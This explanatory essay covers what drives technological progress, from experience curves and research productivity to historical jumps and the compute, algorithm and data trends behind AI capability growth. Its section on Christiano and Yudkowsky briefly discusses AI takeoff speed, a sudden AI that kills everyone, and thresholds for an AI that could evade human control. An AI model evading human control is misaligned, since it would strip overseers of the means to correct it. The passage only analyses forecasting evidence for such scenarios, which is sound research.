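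### Physical scaling and progress before production

Geometry makes some technologies easier to improve than others. If engineers shrink every feature on a chip by 10 per cent in length and width, about 23 per cent more components fit in the same area. A technology whose performance depends on length alone would gain only 11 per cent from the same reduction. Other technologies improve when they are made larger. Doubling every dimension of a storage tank multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so each litre of capacity needs half as much wall material if the wall can stay the same thickness.

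This explains how much a technology improves when its size changes, but not how engineers achieve that change. They still have to find a way to print smaller features, and a tank eventually becomes too large to build or transport. Chips have probably improved so quickly because designers could keep shrinking their features for decades, whereas tanks soon reached a practical size limit.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved greatly before anyone was selling them. With no commercial production to learn from or scale up, neither Wright's law nor economies of scale could explain the gains. Funk and Magee attribute them to research that created new materials, changed processes and reduced the size of features. In a later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "What Does Innovation Today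 Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?", Funk adds that new materials accounted for most of the rapid improvements.

The study disproves the idea that costs fall only because firms produce more. It can't show how much production contributes later, because the researchers selected technologies that had improved in the laboratory. Once a product reaches the market, most improvement may come from learning on the factory floor, or it may still come from research while sales grow at the same time.

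### The rising cost of research

If research drives progress, the speed of progress depends on how much research each improvement takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some measure, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of effective researchers. They calculated the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

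Semiconductors are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Transistor density grew steadily by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort in the industry rose eighteenfold. Each doubling of density therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, and research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, or by half every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

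On this account, chips improved at a steady exponential rate because effort grew exponentially, as we would expect from the search model of McNerney and colleagues.

Critics object to measuring progress in percentages, because adding 35 per cent to a chip with billions of transistors means adding far more transistors than adding 35 per cent to one with a few thousand. Between 1971 and 2014, density rose roughly three-million-fold while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each researcher was adding vastly more transistors by the end. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity in whole economies grows by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, in which case we should expect percentage returns to fall. This objection changes how to interpret the result, but sustaining the same percentage growth still took more and more people, which remains a problem for anyone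 who wants to extend an exponential.

Others doubt that all the extra researchers were working on the same problem, since chip companies also do research to save power and to design new kinds of product. Bloom and colleagues counted the research effort in several ways and found a large fall in productivity each time. Rival firms also duplicate one another's work. If effectiveness rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times as many are about four times as effective, and research productivity fell by a factor of about four rather than 18.

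Another difficulty resembles Nordhaus's. Chip sales grew enormously, and a richer industry would have spent more on research whether or not progress required it. The industry also treated Moore's law as a target, which would tend to keep the growth rate constant regardless of effort. Some evidence also points the other way. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites work by Magee and colleagues in which performance kept growing exponentially in some technologies even though the number of new patents did not. But patents are a rough measure of effort, since a field can spend more on each one.

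The evidence for falling research productivity is good, but the estimated size of the fall depends on assumptions about duplication and which research to count. More research also does not always lower costs. In India's research-intensive industries, unit costs tended to rise with experience, perhaps because the research went into making products better instead of cheaper.

### Knowledge borrowed from other fields

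A technology may also improve quickly because the technologies around it do. Better lasers, for instance, help the makers of optical disks without any extra research on disks. In a 2020 paper on estimating improvement rates, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee looked for signs of this borrowing in the network formed by patents' citations of earlier patents. They measured a patent's centrality by how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They then compared this with its centrality in randomly rewired versions of the network, so that the patent's age and field would not distort the result.

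Across 30 technologies with known rates of improvement, average centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. It accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation, roughly twice as much as Basnet and Magee accounted for by counting words that signal interactions between parts. The correlation doesn't show whether fast-improving technologies are more central in the network because they borrow more from other fields or because other fields borrow more from technologies that improve quickly.

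Singh, Triulzi and Magee then applied the method to nearly the whole American patent system in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They sorted about five million patents into 1,757 fields, each containing the patents that share one category in the American classification and one in the international classification. In their formula, a field's estimated yearly improvement rate is proportional to e^(6.2X), where X is its average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by nearly 1.9.

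| Field | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Client-server network management | 228.8% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Candles | 2.8% |
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment | 1.9% |

The fields improved by an average of 19 per cent a year, but more than 60 per cent of them improved by less than 12.5 per cent. Only 201 improved faster than integrated circuits, which improved by 36.5 per cent a year. The twenty fastest all involved software, and the slowest were mostly simple mechanical devices such as handles, hangers and tow hitches. Moore's law therefore describes an unusually fast technology, and assuming a similar rate for a new technology means assuming that it belongs to a small minority.

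The figures for software are much less reliable than the rest. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so the formula was based on little or no software data. Basnet and Magee used largely the same data, and the fastest of the 27 fields they studied improved by 65 per cent a year. At 228.8 per cent a year, client-server network management would become about 150,000 times better in a decade, and it is hard to say what quantity could have grown that much.

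Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a field accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in estimated rates of improvement. If patents reflect research effort, fields with more research effort don't improve much faster than others. This is compatible with the findings of Bloom and colleagues, which concern growth in effort within one field over time. The result is a little less informative than it appears, because the adjustments to centrality already remove part of any effect of field size.

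Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested borrowing more directly, by asking whether a field grows faster when the fields it cites are growing. They used 9.8 million American patents from 1836 to 2017, divided into about 650 fields. In the long run, their model implies

growth of a field = own research term + β × average growth of the fields it draws on

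where the average gives each field, including the field itself, a weight equal to its share of citations. The own research term is the growth of the field's research effort multiplied by a constant, α.

They work through a small case in which two fields draw equally on each other and on themselves (α and β are both 0.5). Research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in the first field and 5 per cent in the second. Knowledge would grow at those same rates if the fields did not borrow from each other, but with borrowing it grows by 2.75 per cent in the first and 4.25 per cent in the second. If research growth in the first field doubles to 4 per cent, knowledge growth rises to 4.25 per cent in that field and to 4.75 per cent in the second, even though the second field's research growth has not changed.

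Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. A value above 1 would make growth accelerate without limit. At 0.94, an increase in every field's own research term would eventually raise growth everywhere by about 17 times as much (1/(1 − 0.94) ≈ 16.7). A multiplier this large is reason to suspect that β is overestimated. Neighbouring fields can also grow together because of a shared cause, such as a boom in consumer electronics, and the model would count that as borrowing. When the researchers rewired the citation links at random, the correlation between neighbours' growth disappeared. This rules out a boom that affects all fields equally as the explanation, but not one confined to related fields.

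The forecasts are more convincing than the estimate of β. Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 2002 and predicted patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017. The model's average error was about 20 percentage points smaller than that of standard methods that treat each field separately, and 28 points smaller when they gave the model the true future growth of each field's neighbours. Without that information, its forecasts were better on average in only 63 per cent of fields. The model predicts numbers of patents, and nobody has yet shown how these translate into lower costs.

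Later work suggests that a technology's improvement depends on the pattern of its links to other fields as well as on progress in those fields. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million patents and found that the links and the progress were equally important in the long run. A surge of invention in neighbouring fields helped relatively quickly, while the benefits of stronger links took longer to appear but lasted longer.

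### When the choice of driver matters

A forecaster can ignore all this as long as conditions stay the same. In the example for Nordhaus's objection, log cost falls by 0.06 a year while log cumulative production grows by 0.20. A pure time trend, a pure experience curve with an exponent of 0.3, and the true mixture of the two all fit that history perfectly. The table shows the cost after ten more years, as a share of today's, if production grows faster or slower than before.

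| Yearly growth in log cumulative production | Time trend | Experience curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, as before | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.40 | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 86% | 64% |

The columns differ only where production growth changes, so a few wartime years are much more useful than decades of smooth data.

While chip makers increased their research effort by nearly 7 per cent a year, forecasts based only on the date were as accurate as forecasts based on research spending. The time trend would have become inaccurate if that effort had then stopped growing. Assuming that research productivity falls as chip density rises, at the rate implied by the figures of Bloom and colleagues, growth in density would have dropped from 35 per cent a year to half that within about fifteen years, while the time trend would still have predicted 35 per cent.

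## Does progress come steadily or in jumps?

An average improvement of 35 per cent a year could come from a small gain every month or from one huge jump every decade. In 2005 the business researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets. The technologies improved in irregular steps, with little improvement in between, rather than along a single S-curve.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it. In tests on 25 technologies, with 804 yearly observations in all, the model forecast better than traditional smooth curves. Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. Technologies with more competitors tended to improve in smaller steps after longer waits. These results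 are evidence against a smooth exponential, but not against Farmer and Lafond's random walk, in which each year's change can differ greatly from the average.

### Records in nine fields

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, looked for the same pattern in more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks. Their nine datasets cover superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing, several kinds of programming and research competition, and laboratory experiments in which chains of people took turns improving a wheel. One dataset contains 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. For each task, they put the attempts in order and marked each one that beat all earlier ones. They measured the waits between these marked attempts by the number of attempts rather than in years.

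All nine datasets showed three patterns. First, records came in bursts separated by very long waits, and a few of these waits took up most of the attempts. Second, the waits did not become less important as a task went on. Third, the attempts since the last record stayed, on average, a roughly constant share of all attempts so far.

The number of records also grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would if every attempt were a random draw from the same pool, as in Muth's search model. In that model, the chance of a record on the nth attempt is 1/n, so a thousand attempts would yield about 7.5 records and ten thousand only about 9.8. If every attempt instead had the same chance of setting a record, ten times as many attempts would yield ten times as many records.

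Records also tended to cluster in time. Another might come soon after a recent record, but when a task had gone a long time without one, the next was usually still a long way off.

### Resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain these regularities with a model in which each solution has many components, each with its own score. An innovator sometimes makes a radical reset, drawing new random scores for every component. Otherwise, the innovator refines the best existing solution by redrawing only one component. If this sets a record, the search moves to the next component; if not, the innovator tries the same one again.

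Bursts occur because a new component is usually easy to improve. A component that has not been beaten in a hundred attempts is probably very good already, so the next attempt will probably fail too. The components in this model do not interfere with one another, so the long waits between improvements arise without the bottlenecks that make progress erratic in McNerney and colleagues' model.

After n attempts, if Q attempts have passed since the last record, the chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is roughly

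1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

The first factor is the chance that no reset produces a record in that time, and the second is the chance that no refinement does. The table shows the formula's results for a task with 1,000 attempts so far.

| Attempts since the last record | Chance of a record in the next 10 | Chance of a record in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 55% |
| 500 | 3% | 24% |

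Progress is therefore somewhat predictable in the short run, because the time since the last record indicates how likely the next few attempts are to set another. The long run is much harder to predict, because a single wait can be longer than hundreds of ordinary waits combined, so luck does not average out as it does when many small accidents cancel. If records were independent and tasks averaged 100 of them, the standard deviation between tasks would be at most 10. In the data, the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the average, so some tasks had far more records than others in the same field. In the model, going from a thousand attempts to a million reduces the standard deviation, relative to the average, by only about 30 per cent.

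This unpredictability is in the number of records, which counts a tiny improvement the same as an enormous one. A field could have a very uncertain number of records and still improve by a fairly predictable amount, so the result does not contradict the hindcasts of costs.

The evidence on AI is also thinner than it looks from the total. The AI tasks averaged 27 attempts each, too few to show much about the long run, and one data science website, Kaggle, supplied about 85 per cent of all the solutions.

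The model's main predictions hold for any mixture that includes some refinements, even one with no resets. Yin and Wang regard this as a strength because it would explain why such different fields behave alike. But it also means we can infer little from the three regularities about how often radical innovations occur or whether they matter.

A separate test supports the role of refinement more directly. If people improve the best existing solution, they should set more records when they can see it. The organisers of a series of programming contests at first published every solution immediately, but in later contests they hid solutions for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same interval. Part of this comparison is between contests that may have differed in other ways, but records also came faster within the same contest once solutions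 became visible.

In closed data science competitions, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n. Yin and Wang suggest that AI companies that keep their best models secret may have a similar advantage, but did not test this.

### Electronic components, year by year

M'Hamdi and Jeong studied jumps over calendar time and ignored small ones. In their catalogue of 1.74 million electronic components, they counted a year as an advance for an attribute if its frontier improved by more than about 26 per cent. Across the 29 attributes they studied closely, 49 of the 63 runs of advances lasted only one year.

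They then looked at 73 three-year windows, each beginning with an advance. The first year contributed an average of 79.3 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Under steady growth, that year would contribute a third.

The 79.3 per cent figure is easy to misread because every window begins with a large gain by design. Suppose an attribute has a one in five chance of jumping by 40 per cent each year, regardless of earlier years, and otherwise stays the same. In windows that begin with a jump, the first year would then contribute 81 per cent of the gain on average. The figure is therefore good evidence that progress in these components is lumpy, but it does not show that an advance uses up the opportunities for the next few years. Defining the frontier as the best value to date also adds to the lumpiness, because one unusually good year produces a step followed by a flat stretch.

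The timing of advances gave only weak support for bursts. Across the larger set of 204 attributes, advances were slightly more likely soon after a previous one. But this pattern was no longer distinguishable from chance once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for advances being more common in some eight-year periods than in others. They had only 109 complete intervals between advances, so they could have missed a modest effect.

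Adding twenty market indicators made M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts worse. They scored each forecast by how often it gave a higher probability to a year with an advance than to a year without one, where guessing would score 0.5. The indicators lowered the score by an average of 0.042, and the score fell in 15 of 19 test years. They also made the model overconfident. When it gave advances an average probability of 35 per cent, they occurred only 10 per cent of the time.

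### Large jumps in history

A 26 per cent gain is small compared with the jumps that some people expect from AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the AI research group AI Impacts, searched history for much larger gains. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, found data on related measures, and extrapolated each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential. They measured the size of a jump by how many years ahead of the trend a result arrived.

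For example, suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, the increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since it took only five years, the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

Researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 38 trends, caused by 63 events. Only ten of the events caused a jump that was both large and robust. These jumps appeared in 12 of the trends, at an average rate of about one per thousand years in each trend, and made up 14 per cent of total progress.

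*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. The clearest is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other events include the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the discovery of a ceramic superconductor in 1987.

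The size of some of these jumps depends on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. No ship exceeded it for about forty years, so the curve that made it look least surprising would have predicted later ship sizes very poorly.

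The survey probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* considered 50 technologies and found what looked like big jumps in 12. If closer checking confirmed a third of these, 8 per cent of the technologies would have a large, robust jump, compared with 32 per cent of the trends in the AI Impacts survey. One reply suggested that even 8 per cent may be too high. The two figures also cover different spans of history, so neither is easy to convert into a probability for the next decade.

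Jumps were more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. These features had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A possible reason is that few people were trying hard to maximise these features, so one determined builder could go far beyond everyone else. Grace raises this as a question for further research and did not test it.

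Large jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a relatively sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until around the 1987 discovery, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. This pattern resembles the bursts that Yin and Wang found, although Grace warns that the observation was a quick one and needs checking.

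Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, noticed other patterns in major advances. The first version of a new technology is usually too poor to be of much practical use. The first transatlantic cable, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The atomic bomb is the main exception, because its first version was already devastating. Progress also often speeds up both before and after the advance, and experts often disagree about which approach will work until somebody succeeds. Korzekwa did not check these patterns systematically, and most of the examples came from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps.

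The survey covered two AI trends, and neither jumped ten or more years ahead of trend. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of trend stands out. The neural network AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012, was also only a few years ahead, but the trend used for that comparison is based on only two years of earlier results.

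### How jumps can add up to a smooth trend

The same technology can show a smooth yearly trend and a jumpy series of records, partly because a jump in one measure may not appear in another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same power. The first transatlantic cable carried short messages much faster than ships did, but ships were still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

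Averaging also hides jumps. For example, suppose an index averages 100 separate tasks on a logarithmic scale, and each year every task has a one in ten chance of a tenfold improvement and otherwise makes no progress. Each task improves only in jumps, but the index will grow by an average of 26 per cent a year, and in about three quarters of years its growth will be between roughly 17 and 35 per cent.

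Averaging smooths out the jumps in this example because the tasks jump independently. If one new method improved all 100 tasks at once, the index would jump too. This is more likely in AI than in most technologies, because a single training method can improve a model's performance at translation, programming and mathematics together. The smoothness of a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore suggests that such general jumps have been small or frequent so far, although it doesn't rule out a larger one.

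Whether we count attempts or years matters just as much. Suppose a 50-year-old field goes without an advance for as many attempts as people have made in its entire history. If they make the same number of attempts every year, the wait will last another 50 years. If the total number of attempts so far doubles every year, it will last one year. Growing effort shortens long waits until they hardly show on a yearly chart, which may be part of why progress in chips looked so steady.

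### Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who both think advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, have long disagreed about whether it will arrive gradually. AI Impacts gives Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, which is still very fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone.

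Christiano's main argument is economic. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies will use it and invest heavily in improving it. He accepts that AI performance at the board game Go rose abruptly, but attributes this to a large laboratory taking over a problem that small teams had worked on. Such a jump is much harder in an industry where many competitors already spend billions.

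Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse design can have a vastly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, yet they have far less than a tenth of our impact on the world. An AI might also need to cross some threshold before it can do anything dramatic, and regulation could keep weaker systems from changing the economy much in the meantime. He thinks people will always be able to find some smooth curve afterwards, but it may not have helped them predict when the important events would happen.

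The historical record supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky on how performance improves. Large, robust jumps were rare even in a sample chosen to contain them, and they were less common in measures of overall performance than in incidental features. The bursts in the AI data are weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because they could consist entirely of small improvements. The 26 per cent advances in electronics are also far too small to resemble a sudden takeover.

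But the same record supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, because steady progress in the speed and range of aeroplanes produced a large jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, only some six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. It could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so aeroplanes did not yet affect the record for crossing times. The first aeroplane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

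Grace notes that someone could have predicted a similar jump, from long-range missiles, by watching rocket speeds approach the speed needed to cross an ocean. This required knowing the threshold. Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for an AI that could take over research or evade human control, or whether there is a single one, so a smooth trend in test scores is much less useful for predicting when such an AI might arrive.

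The two men struggled to find a nearer event for which their theories gave different predictions. They settled on whether an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, by 2025 (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level without tools and under the same time limits as human contestants, according to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

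Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly better, but it was only about twice as high as Christiano's, so the result should at most roughly double our confidence in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Christiano suggested an even smaller change would be reasonable because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

The result is also weak evidence for sudden progress. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* points out that Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, and a gold medal usually takes five. AI improved at mathematics much faster than Christiano expected, but a system just below the gold threshold came first, as the gradual view predicts. Their main disagreement, about world output, remains untested because output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, let alone within one year.

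## Do the same drivers explain the growth of AI capabilities?

Developers have four main ways to make an AI model more capable. They can train it with more compute, find methods that need less compute for the same result, give it more or better data, or let it compute for longer while it answers. Training compute plays much the same role in AI as cumulative production does in an experience curve, but developers control it far more directly.

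### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text. For each token in the training data (a word or piece of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the correct token becomes more probable. The average error of these predictions is the loss. A scaling law relates the loss to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

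loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D.

Suppose that E is 1.7 and the other two terms are each 0.5, so the loss is 2.7. Let both exponents be 0.3, close to the values that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues estimated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text takes 100 times as much compute. Each of the two terms shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, so the loss falls to 2.2. The model's uncertainty about the next token is then equivalent to choosing among about nine equally likely tokens (e^2.2), down from about 15 (e^2.7).

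In this example, 90 per cent of the loss above E remains after each doubling of compute. This has the same form as Wright's law with a progress ratio of 90 per cent, so Sahal's identity applies here too. The loss above E falls by 21 per cent a year if compute grows fivefold every year, and by 13 per cent if it grows 2.5-fold.

The two laws have very different inputs, however. Cumulative production grows only as fast as customers buy, whereas a developer chooses how much compute to use to train each model. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) points out that researchers can measure compute precisely and vary it in controlled experiments. Nordhaus's objection to experience curves is therefore weak here, because the experiments show directly that more compute lowers the loss.

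A scaling law describes how much a model's loss falls when its developer uses more compute, which is not the same as technological progress. A developer who repeated the same training run every year would get the same loss each time, whereas under Wright's law a factory's unit costs keep falling even if its output is steady.

Useful abilities also don't improve steadily as a model's loss falls. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from the early years of large language models, gives the example of predicting the next number from a simple random-number generator. A model fails until it has learned the procedure and then succeeds every time, so this ability can appear suddenly as models grow. Average scores over many tasks rise much more smoothly because averaging hides the jumps in individual tasks, as it does in other technologies.

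### Chips and spending

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

Developers increased training compute by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018: the number of chips grew 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Together these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which doesn't account for all of the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

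Faster chips help less if they cost more, but Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold each quarter rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and the gain on a real task can be quite different.

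Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from mid-2024 would have badly underestimated the improvement over the next eighteen months.

Spending on chips grew even faster. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold increase, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in computing power sold over this period. From the start of 2024, spending and performance per dollar contributed about equally.

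In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely if the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold. If the largest training run used 2 per cent of the computation that the world's AI chips can do in a year, its share would double every year at these rates, reaching 64 per cent after five years and exceeding the total supply after six.

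The obvious remedy is to build more chips and data centres, but Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building faster would require dramatic economic changes. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings or outside finance.

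Developers also need chips to run trained models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the same chips' arithmetic capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents grew faster because it depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, both of which had improved faster than arithmetic.

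*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the finding, describes how Epoch AI modelled requests in which the chips already hold 262,000 tokens of earlier context and process about 1,000 new ones. On this modelled workload, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, an older Nvidia chip, but moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 should bring only a 2.2-fold gain. Epoch AI therefore expects capacity for agents to grow more slowly. In a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

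### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. It is hard to measure because training compute has grown as training methods have improved, so a regression on past AI models can't easily separate their effects. Regressions for experience curves have the same problem separating the effect of cumulative production from that of time.

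*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, although the 95 per cent range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

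Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing models that differ only in scale. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability on their combined benchmark scale and F is its training compute. The slope k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Meta released its Llama models in families whose members differ in size but share the same training recipe, so differences within a family can be used to estimate k. The average over three families was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

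Fixing k made it possible to calculate b for every other model with known training compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which was slightly more than half of the total growth in capability. A developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to match a year of better algorithms with compute alone.

This estimate is very sensitive to k, because k divides the exponent. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold gain per year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a twentyfold gain. The estimate ranges from no gain to a fiftyfold gain when statistical error is also included. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

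Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the scale of frontier models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale. The remaining factor was only about 2.6 over the whole period, or 9 per cent a year.

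The gain from a new method can depend on scale. Suppose that the loss above E falls as C^(−0.10) with an old method and as C^(−0.15) with a new one, where C now stands for compute, and that the two perform equally well at a compute of 1. The old method then needs a compute of 1,000 to match the new one at 100, so the new method is ten times as efficient at that scale. The old method needs a million to match the new one at 10,000, which makes the new method a hundred times as efficient. A developer with a small budget therefore gains much less from the same invention.

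Algorithmic efficiency and training compute are therefore not independent causes of progress. If training compute had stayed at its 2012 level, most of the measured gain in efficiency would not have appeared. Epoch AI's essay on compute gives another reason to suspect a link. In chess engines and in programs that solve logical and optimisation problems, better algorithms and better hardware have contributed about equally to progress, which would be an odd coincidence if algorithms came only from theoretical insight. The essay tentatively concludes that faster computers help improve algorithms, either by letting researchers test more ideas or by making practical some methods that were too slow before.

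Estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. A method that helps on only one benchmark raises efficiency there without improving AI in general, so estimates from a single benchmark are probably too high. Training and answering questions may also become more efficient at different rates. Tadepalli's weighted combination of four estimates gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

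### Data

Hoffmann and colleagues found that as a developer's compute grows, parameters and data should increase at about the same rate. The best amount of data then grows with about the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of training text should grow about 2.2-fold each year. This rate is calculated from the scaling law, not measured.

Data therefore doesn't need to grow nearly as fast as compute, which is one reason the essay on compute predicted that data would be the lesser constraint. It cites a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that low-quality text from the internet could sustain the trend until at least 2030. Developers can also use existing models to generate training data, which partly makes up for a shortage of text but requires more compute. Training models in specialised skills is harder because the relevant data may be scarce and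 expensive to collect.

Data quality also matters, but it is not a separate category in the usual breakdown. If a developer removes duplicated or useless text and the model then learns faster, researchers count the gain as algorithmic efficiency.

### The price of an answer

Many recent models produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. This raises scores on hard questions, but it also means that a record score may reflect higher spending on running the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. The price per token can be a misleading guide to this cost. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new model uses five times as many per answer, the price of an answer only halves.

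The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price, both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems. This is a fall of 80 to 90 per cent a year, compared with 57 per cent for genome sequencing in Farmer and Lafond's data. The period is only nineteen months, though, and prices may fall unusually fast soon after a capability first appears. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year for different levels of performance.

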